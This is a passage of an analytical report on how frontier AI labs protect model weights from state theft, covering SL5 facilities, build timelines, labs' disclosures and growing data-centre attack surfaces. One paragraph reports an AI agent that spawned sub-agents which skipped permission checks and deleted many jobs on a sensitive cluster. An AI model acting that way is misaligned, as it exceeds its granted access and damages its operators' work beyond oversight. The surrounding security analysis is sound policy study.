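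A building like this suits a finished model because the model no longer changes. Operators load it once, and afterwards only questions and answers have to cross the boundary. But during training, engineers keep changing the code and bringing in data. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let them resume after a fault, and a thief could steal any of these copies. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) report in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that hardware at the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, which makes it difficult to keep technicians out.

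RAND says that such inference centres "can be built today with proven technologies". It also recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so the technology exists but there is not yet a finished plan to build from. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because they would be too restrictive for general use. This is still progress, since in May 2025 Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a lab could run models for users at SL5 at all.

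The main weakness of an inference centre is that the model can be trained under weaker security, for example at SL3, before the lab moves it into an SL5 building. If a state copied the final checkpoint before the move, the new building would not keep the model from that state. The lab would also have to find and destroy all its other copies. An inference centre is therefore most useful for a model that turns out to be dangerous or valuable only after training, provided nobody has already stolen it.

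### Missing standards and a national programme

Labs and builders also lack an agreed standard to work from, so labs have to improvise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used security standards in February and found that they were not designed for AI training. They assume that defenders can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, but most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside the building, often too fast for ordinary monitoring tools. They also give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, and on the separate network administrators use to restart and update machines, where one break-in can spread through the whole cluster. The foundation recommended adding to the existing NIST catalogue, which is what Thiergart and colleagues did.

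NIST's own work is at an earlier stage. Its draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, came out on 27 July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September. The draft analyses threats as groundwork for later guidelines. It mentions that some high-security data centres could limit the speed of incoming and outgoing data, much as the SL5 Standard requires. But it covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate project. Those areas include most of the work that takes longest. Wiley Rein notes that the draft is voluntary for companies, but that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts. A lab would lose time by waiting for official guidance, but might build something that fails to meet it if it starts sooner.

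Nevo's two- to three-year government sprint would begin with a feasibility study of sites, construction requirements and legal powers. Its pilot facilities would run models but not pretrain them, as in RAND's design. Operators would also use these facilities to train staff and test equipment. The government would own the full-scale sites that followed.

The sprint would also fund research on chips and software. Nevo wants new hardware protections to reach at least level 5 on the nine-level scale that engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. At that level, components have worked in a realistic test environment, but chip makers would still have to build them into products that labs could buy. Nevo also proposes that intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every quarter using real state methods, which commercial testers cannot fully imitate. On 30 November 2026, *Eight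 Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

### A critical path from January 2027

How long a project takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. The table shows a simplified critical path for a lab that decides in January 2027 to train and run its best model at SL5. Only the last duration has a source, and the others are round-number assumptions because the published plans do not give durations.

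| Task | Can start after | Duration | Basis | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and overall design | Decision | 6 months | Assumption | June 2027 |
| Hiring and vetting staff | Decision | 18 months | Assumption | June 2028 |
| Shielded training site | Requirements | 24 months | Assumption; Thiergart and colleagues expect years | June 2029 |
| AI chips with the required protections | Requirements | 30 months | Assumption; Thiergart and colleagues say "years" | December 2029 |
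| Moving in, testing and activation | All of the above | 6 months | Task Force's aim | June 2030 |

The chips determine the completion date here. Getting them a year sooner would bring SL5 forward by only six months, because the lab would then be waiting for the building. Faster vetting would save no time, and vetting could take twice as long as assumed without delaying the project. If the chips already on sale by then were good enough, the lab could finish in December 2029.

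Preparing a facility only to run a finished model would be quicker. Suppose the lab decides in January 2027, then spends a year on detailed design and a prototype, six months fitting out a building that already has government approval, and six months on activation. It would finish in December 2028, with its staff vetted just in time. With a January 2027 decision, then, the lab could meet the Task Force's 2028 target only for inference. It could meet the 2029 target for training only if it did not have to wait for new chips.

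These dates are probably optimistic. RAND's older five-year figure would run to January 2032, and Nevo's sprint would end between January 2029 and January 2030 with full-scale construction still to come. The table leaves out permits, reluctant suppliers and the unsolved problem of screening data. AI may speed up design and software work but is less likely to speed up construction.

But some labs may have already done part of the work. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 Standard, and MATS, a research training programme, says that Thiergart's team is building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. This could shorten the first stage, but it would shorten the wait for chips only if the labs have also persuaded a manufacturer to change its designs.

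## What developers disclose and what outside reviewers report

Based on public evidence, the leading AI labs are not on track to withstand attacks by states before their models can do AI research by themselves. The evidence is most complete for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3.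 The difference matters more for defending against criminals than against states, because stopping even a routine operation by an intelligence agency requires SL4.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3, and that SL3 is well below what a lab needs against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on cybersecurity did not match what they say about the danger, and that they could do much more and should be required to.

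Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is fair because an outsider can't see how a company has set up its permissions or whether anyone responds to the alarms. But reviewers without access could overrate a company's security as easily as underrate it. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and Faisal does not say what evidence the reviewers used.

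The objection also does not change the most important finding, because Anthropic has written in its own reports that its protections do not cover the most capable state attackers. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic has reached SL3 or narrowly missed it, and none of these accounts puts either company at SL4.

### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic rates its protections on its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), which cover both theft and misuse by customers. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is a separate standard from RAND's SL3. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security part as protecting model weights against non-state attackers.

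In the same month Anthropic narrowed the standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the standard was mainly meant to address people who might use AI to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic thought a widely shared way around a model's safeguards would give dangerous help to more people than a theft would, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk.

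This reasoning fits the danger Anthropic had in mind, but it hardly applies to a foreign state that wants the model for itself, because that state needs to steal it only once.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND expects a lab at SL3 to stop insiders with real access. A reader of these public documents alone could therefore conclude that Anthropic was aiming slightly below SL3, close to where the reviewers reportedly placed it.

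The February report also excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through new attack methods or by compromising an insider. It likewise excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build attacks from zero-days. Anthropic wrote that defending against such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

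Anthropic published its next Risk Report six months later, on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, as were states using new zero-day chains, which are attacks that combine several unknown flaws. Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers. But Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' networks, just as RAND couldn't inspect Anthropic's, so the statement is better evidence about Anthropic than about other developers.

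Anthropic's model weights became more valuable between February and August. Its best model in February was Claude Opus 4.6. By August it had Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which it was using heavily for its own coding and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi wrote that it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, and objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds compute providers and as the incentive to steal grows.

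### Ten controls and some mistakes

Both reports list the same ten controls, four of which would hinder an attacker who had already broken in. Limits on outgoing traffic make copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice, and cloud storage rules stop anyone from saving the weights outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic also separates networks of different sensitivity, so that an attacker in one cannot easily reach the next, and searches its combined logs for unusual patterns.

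The other six make it harder to impersonate an employee or misuse an employee's access. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. Staff log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page can't copy, and they can reach the weights only from devices that Anthropic manages and that run only approved software. People with special cloud privileges must log in again every hour, and the system rejects their commands if they come from an unapproved network, so stolen credentials should be useless on a thief's own computer.

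These measures are well suited to stopping a gang with stolen passwords, but a state with zero-days might not need a password. It may be able to run commands from inside an approved program that has an unknown flaw, and a flaw in the approval system might let it skip the second employee's approval. This is presumably part of why RAND wants the critical protections at SL4 to be in hardware. Software enforces most of Anthropic's ten controls, though the company may have others that it keeps secret.

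The public can't judge how well the controls work. In February Anthropic marked a redaction on only one of the ten controls, the second employee's approval. By August it had redacted caveats on six, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that it did not identify which. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses, or it may have become more careful about describing them.

In a risk report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider the errors a significant danger for that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

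The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic discovered this in April 2026 only because of an outside tip. It cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they never reached the weights.

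In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A thief who copied a file would leave no such obvious sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but in August its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

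### Why Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

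The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For an AI that can automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plan for such an AI includes research projects on extreme security and thorough records of its AI development, but does not specify a Security Level.

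Anthropic would hold itself to something like the industry standard in two situations. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a highly capable model, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models had strong safety measures, it would match those measures, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies in a close race that includes even one careless company.

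For weight theft, the case for this policy depends on how similar the labs' models are. If two labs have equally good models and only one improves its security, a state can steal from the other, so the first lab's effort doesn't keep the technology out of the state's hands. But if the first lab's model is much better, its security protects technology that the state can't steal elsewhere. Anthropic's policy covers the case where a lab has a clear lead, but it requires evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and even a model that is only a few months ahead could be valuable to a thief.

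Anthropic recommends security that would stop even top-tier states from using stolen weights to cause a catastrophe, and says this would probably mean about SL4. But RAND designed SL4 to defend against routine state operations, and a model that could automate AI research would surely attract top-priority operations.

The threshold at which Anthropic recommends SL4 may also come too late. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. In July 2026 the company clarified that a model would not meet the second test if AI only kept progress from slowing. Such a model could still give a country with weaker AI a large boost, so a state might want to steal it before the threshold is crossed.

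### Anthropic's dated security goals

Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. On 2 April 2026 it announced that it had begun two security projects. One is a mock research environment with extreme security, and the other is a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the people and resources for a broader effort to strengthen its existing systems. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period when it thought powerful AI might arrive. Taken literally, this puts the earliest date for an isolated research network between May 2027 and May 2028. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is compatible with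 that.

The delay was defensible, since quick improvements protect models that already exist. It could still do harm if Anthropic uses the mock environment to work out what buildings and hardware it needs. In the critical path from January 2027 set out earlier, finishing the requirements four and a half months late would delay completion by the same amount.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the aims of both projects. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and had examined which systems would take longest to adapt for air-gapped work. Most of the effort went into measuring how much productivity researchers would lose. Anthropic had put less effort into physical security because it gave other work priority. It had listed the controls it would need and had begun to introduce them. It also planned to run finished models in isolated environments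 "in the near future".

That order makes sense because a finished model is much easier to isolate than one in training. Anthropic also has some experience isolating finished models. According to its February report, it supplied versions of Claude for national security work through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users need clearances. The most capable version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic was also selling ordinary Sonnet 4.5 through commercial clouds, so a thief could target that model without breaking into a classified network.

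In its broader effort to strengthen its systems, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a private list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform. The published version of the plan does not tie the list to a RAND level, so Anthropic could meet the deadline and still be at SL3. It gives no date for SL4 or SL5.

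On the same page, Anthropic warns that AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". Anthropic expects to have completed most of its goals by then. Its list of the main ones includes the two research projects and a system for recording and checking all important AI development, due on 1 January 2027, but not the July effort to strengthen its systems. If early 2027 means the first quarter, Anthropic could have such an AI for at least three months before it finishes that effort, and it would still have to reach SL4.

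The AI may come later, since "plausible" is weaker than a forecast. But security work can be delayed too, as it was when Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research projects to free resources for the July effort. In a post about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic called it critical that alignment and security "mature faster than capabilities advance", but its own dates allow for capabilities to advance faster.

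### What the other labs have promised

The other companies' promises are harder to compare, partly because few of them use RAND's scale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security practices such as access management and audits for models whose abilities OpenAI rates as High. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

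In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Delaying a release limits what customers can do with a model but does not protect it from theft, because the weights are on the company's servers as soon as training produces them. A state that copied them could use the model before its launch.

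Google DeepMind tied its recommendations most directly to RAND's levels. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Like Anthropic's scale, these recommendations go no higher than SL4.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. If a model reached the highest risk category, Meta would stop development, restrict access to a few experts and protect the model from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a security standard that only required stopping motivated non-state attackers.

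All four documents tie the required security to a model's capabilities, not to a date. A lab that waits until a model reaches the SL4 threshold before it starts building and hiring will hold that model at a lower security level until the work is finished. Companies also revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the 2025 wording shows how the other companies approached the problem but may no longer bind them.

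Labs have also recruited people who know how states attack. OpenAI, for example, appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board in 2024. These recruits can tell a lab which security measures to build, but building them still takes just as long.

Labs occasionally let outsiders test their defences. In September 2026 CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI using Claude. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws before criminals do, and was the latest in a series of breaches, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

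A break-in of this kind suggests that OpenAI's outer defences could fail against a team far smaller than the ten professionals in an OC3 attack. A state would have more people and time, and no reason to report the flaw. The weights ought to be behind further barriers, so the break-in does not show that anyone could have copied them.

Anthropic probably looks worse in this comparison than it would if every lab disclosed as much as it does. Most of the evidence against it comes from its own reports, and there is much less evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

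| Company | Promised | Disclosed | Externally assessed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most of a private list of improvements by 1 July 2027; recommends about SL4 for the industry once AI automates research | Strongest state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope; ten controls; prototype of a secure research environment | At or just below SL3, reportedly without internal access | What is on the list; when it will reach SL4 or SL5 |
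| OpenAI | Security practices for High models; a halt at Critical until it specifies adequate controls (2025) | Slowed Astra's release over possible critical hacking ability | At or just below SL3; Hacktron broke in | Which attackers could reach the weights; when it will reach SL4 or SL5 |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities (2025) | Recommended levels, but not its current one | Possibly SL3 in December 2024, in Dean's estimate | Whether it meets its own recommendations |
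| Meta | Protection as far as feasible and commercially practicable at the highest risk level (2025) | No RAND level in its framework | No rating in the December coverage | Its current level and which attackers it plans for |
| xAI | Protection against motivated non-state attackers (2025) | No RAND level in its framework | No rating in the December coverage | Its current level and any plan for state attackers |

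## How new data centres enlarge what must be protected

Anthropic aims to finish most of its planned security improvements by July 2027, but by then it will probably be running its models in more buildings, on more kinds of machine and with more partners than it does today. Other labs are growing too. A lab can therefore do a lot of security work in a year and still finish the year with a smaller share of its computers secure.

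The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is a 2.5-fold increase each year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth holds at that 2.5-fold rate, and ignoring retired chips, about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity is always less than a year old, and only a quarter is more than 18 months old.

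The number of buildings is probably growing more slowly than this, because the buildings are getting bigger. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). By June 2025 Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached 300,000, and Epoch AI later put it at roughly 700,000. Big sites help a defender, since one fence and one team of guards can protect more machines. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding around 71% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

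The security problem is therefore growing more slowly than capacity. A lab's exposure depends more on how many separate sites, companies and designs it relies on than on its total capacity.

### What each new site adds

A model's weights must be present wherever the model runs. When a lab opens a site to serve customers, it copies the weight file into storage there, and the machines load it into their chips' memory. A thief who gets into the new site can therefore take the whole model without getting past the defences at any other site. If the site also trains models, it accumulates checkpoints, and if it shares a training run with other sites, it needs a fast link to them. Microsoft, for example, connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train models together.

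The site also needs technicians to replace failed parts, administrators to manage the network, and guards and cleaners. The TechRadar opinion article *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes* gives examples of how physical security fails, including contractors who walk unescorted through a server hall and former employees whose passes still open the doors. It argues that new buildings are more exposed than old ones because established operators already have contracts that keep them spending on security. This is plausible for AI sites, where developers are in a hurry and much of the workforce is temporary.

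Each server comes with a second, smaller computer called the baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to restart and repair the server remotely, independently of the server's operating system. The controller can change how the server starts up and install new firmware, the low-level software inside a component. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

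The controllers communicate over their own management network, which IAPS lists as one route a thief could use to send the weights out of the building. A limit on outgoing traffic therefore gives little protection if it covers only the main connection, and the lab has to cover the other routes at every site.

SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* sets out ten security risks for data centres and AI infrastructure, which Lava Labs published in July 2026 and ordered mainly by severity. The first five are tampered firmware and hardware, weak internal networks, poor separation between customers who share machines, insecure management networks and a compromised supply chain. Lava Labs ranked these highest because they lie beneath the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster.

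The next four are insecure building controls, careless handling of data and files, gaps in certification and provider openness, and insecure supporting services. Slow patching comes last. The order is Lava Labs' judgement, and the list covers every kind of harm to a data centre, including sabotage and outages. But Guo and Tomlinson's draft from the same month also puts firmware among the most significant threats. A lab that rents someone else's building cannot easily inspect most of the top five from outside.

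### More providers and more kinds of chip

If a lab opens a second site with the same provider and equipment, it has to protect more copies of its models and vet more people, but it has already checked the design. If it uses a new provider or a new type of chip, it also has to check a new design.

Anthropic now relies on at least six providers for computing capacity. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, its amended filing for a stock-market listing commits it to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes an earlier draft of the filing that also lists up to $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. InterCapital, an investment site, reports that Anthropic's contract with the sixth provider, SpaceX, is worth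 $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to the Colossus clusters, and that either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

InterCapital counts three chip families in Anthropic's disclosed contracts: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU and Nvidia's chips. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, adds AMD's to the list and describes a network of suppliers on three continents. In 2025, OpenAI announced sites in the United Arab Emirates and Norway and signed chip deals with AMD and Broadcom, while continuing to use Nvidia's chips.

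Some arrangements involve still more parties. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion in which a company set up for the purpose uses investors' money to buy TPUs, which Google designs, and leases them to Anthropic for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. A lab that wants to inspect or alter hardware held this way may need several companies to agree.

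IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many new data centres outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable. A host government may have legal power over the building and its local staff, and a hostile intelligence service may find it easier to operate there than in the United States.

According to the blogger's summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's attack surface (all the places where an attacker could try to get in) grows as it adds capacity from providers whose security is not equally mature. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have defended large clouds for well over a decade, while SpaceX and Nscale are recent entrants. This does not prove that the newer companies are less secure. But a thief can choose the weakest host, so strong average security across providers offers little protection.

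*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. It concludes that Anthropic was probably breaking a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its models. Since May 2025, Anthropic's security standard has not covered theft by sophisticated insiders. If a provider's executives count as insiders, the promise no longer covers them, but they could still steal the weights.

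A lab would be an exception if its chips protected the weights even from the people who run the data centre, because it could then safely use a host it did not trust. But Anthropic would need such protection on all four chip families, and Nvidia's current chips fall short of it.

Using many suppliers makes a lab more resilient to disruption but more vulnerable to theft, because a thief needs a flaw in only one supplier's systems. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says diversification gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab if new capacity arrives late. A flaw in one chip family is also less likely to stop all the work of a lab that uses several.

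### Anthropic's own data centres

Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to the filing reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic gave this plan and its growing use of bare-metal machines as its reasons for adding goals on physical security and platform security to its July 2027 list. A bare-metal machine is a physical server that the customer controls directly, without the cloud provider's software in between.

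Both changes could make theft harder. A lab that constructs its own building can choose the guards and suppliers, and can design in the shielding that SL5 requires. On bare metal, it no longer has to trust the provider's software to keep customers apart.

But the lab also takes over work that an experienced cloud company used to do. It has to defend the cooling and power controls, keep the management network closed and check the firmware on every server. Guo and Tomlinson note that attackers who gain full access to a bare-metal server may be able to implant code that runs before the operating system starts. Anthropic will be learning these jobs in the same months it hopes to finish the rest of its list.

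The new buildings will not replace the rented ones soon either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, is due in the year from 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

### Whether security work can catch up

Suppose a lab has ten sites in January 2027, and none of them meets the standard it wants. The number of sites doubles every year, with new ones opening at an even pace. Bringing a site up to standard takes 18 months from the day it opens, or from January 2027 for the first ten. The table shows the share of sites that meet the standard under three policies. All the numbers are invented, and real labs probably add sites more slowly.

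| Date | Sites open | Every site upgraded after opening | New sites meet the standard from January 2027 | New sites meet the standard from January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| January 2028 | 20 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| July 2028 | 30 | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| January 2029 | 40 | 38% | 38% + 62% = 100% | 38% |
| January 2030 | 80 | 38% | 100% | 88% |
| July 2030 | 120 | 33% | 100% | 100% |

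If a lab doubles its number of sites each year and takes 18 months to upgrade each one after it opens, it secures more sites every year, but the share that is secure stays at slightly over a third. Starting with all ten sites secure would raise this share only temporarily, because by July 2028 those ten would be only a third of its thirty sites. With smooth growth, the share settles at 1 ÷ 2^1.5, or about 35%. If the number of sites grew by a quarter each year instead, the share would be about 72%. Cutting the upgrade time to six months would help almost as much, raising the share to about 71% even with yearly doubling.

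If every new site met the standard when it opened, the lab would need to upgrade only the original ten, and would finish in July 2028. But builders have already designed the sites that will open in 2027. If a site takes two years to design and build, a lab that changes its plans in January 2027 gets its first compliant site in January 2029, as in the last column. It then catches up quickly and finishes in July 2030. Each year of delay in changing the plans adds a year to that date and doubles the number of sites the lab must upgrade.

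### Building security in from the start

The last two columns give the best reason to worry less about growth. A lab that keeps doubling its sites will soon have mostly new ones, and Guo and Tomlinson agree with IAPS that security costs less when it is designed in from the start. Morningstar points out that capacity under contract may not yet have power, permits or a working connection, so some of what Anthropic has agreed to pay for may still be early enough in development for a security requirement to change the design.

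One obstacle is that builders still lack an agreed security standard. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included separate talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 Task Force's additions and a government framework for AI data centres. A developer already building that month had to guess which of the three its customers or regulators would eventually demand. The other obstacle is that builders have a weak incentive to spend the money. IAPS argues that private companies underinvest in security because much of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and on national security.

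The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a way to strengthen that incentive (IFP, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the American transmission grid, would offer data centres a faster connection if they accepted binding security conditions and agreed to use less power when the grid is short. Developers badly want faster connections. Dominion, a utility, had requests for roughly 70 gigawatts in its queue in February 2026, almost three times the highest demand it has ever served.

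The conditions include separating AI workloads from the systems that control power and cooling, strictly limiting suppliers' remote access, and getting an outside assessment before the site starts operating. IFP thinks enforceable national rules for these sites are unlikely before 2028, so the bargain could take effect at least a year sooner.

The bargain would do only a little to protect weights. IFP wants to stop attackers from using a data centre to destabilise the grid, so its conditions cover grid-facing equipment. They would close some routes into the building, such as a cooling contractor's remote login, but they do not require a lab to encrypt its weights, restrict outgoing traffic or vet the people who handle its models. The bargain would also not cover sites abroad or sites that generate all their own power. A government could make weight security a condition of some other benefit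 that developers want, such as land or permits, but it would first need a standard for weight security.

### Keeping the strongest models at a few sites

A lab could also avoid the race by keeping its strongest model at two or three well-protected sites and running weaker models everywhere else. In the example, it would need to upgrade only those sites and could finish in July 2028, no matter how many others opened. This is easier now that individual sites are larger, because one building can do work that used to need several.

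The risk of physical attack is one argument for keeping a model at more than one data centre. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* explains that companies hope to switch to another facility if one goes offline. That works only if the other facility has a copy of the model. After data centres in the Middle East were damaged, a former cybercrime prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that a site could do little about a bomb from an F-16. A lab could keep an encrypted backup elsewhere, with the keys in a third place, but it would still need somewhere secure to run the model.

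The larger difficulty is that customers want the best model available. A lab could keep an unreleased model, such as the "Model 2" that Anthropic was using internally in summer 2026, at a few sites. But once it sells the model widely, it has to use most of its capacity to serve customers, including the capacity it rents from its least mature providers. A state that could not get into the protected sites could wait a few months for the general release and then try the weaker ones.

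## Trials of AI in speeding up security work

AI can probably help a lab become secure months sooner, but not years sooner. In trials during 2026, it sped up finding software flaws, rewriting code in safer languages, writing mathematical proofs about code and testing some defences. It might also speed up design, configuration and documentation, though the evidence is thinner. It barely affects the time needed to construct a building, get new chips from a factory, vet staff or agree a contract, which are the tasks with the longest lead times.

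Even perfect software would leave many ways to steal a model. RAND lists nine categories of attack, which Nevo reproduces, and only five of them mainly concern software, passwords and permissions.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The largest public trial is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to its maintainers. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, some without an outside check, and maintainers had released fixes for 629, about one in eight of the reported flaws and under 2% of the candidates.

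VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but had no such mark. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) reconciles the two counts. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, and 217 of those also have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

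The choice of count matters most for the trend in fixes. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number marked as fixed in VulnCheck's count rose by only 15. Anthropic's broader count of fixes rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 cited in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so VulnCheck's figure makes fixing look much slower than it was. Even on the broader count, the models produced more than 50 new candidates for every new fix.

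The main bottleneck is a shortage of people to check and report the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The number of experts who can check the results has not grown as much, and Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves, which shifts the work to maintainers but does not reduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later lowered its totals because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another.

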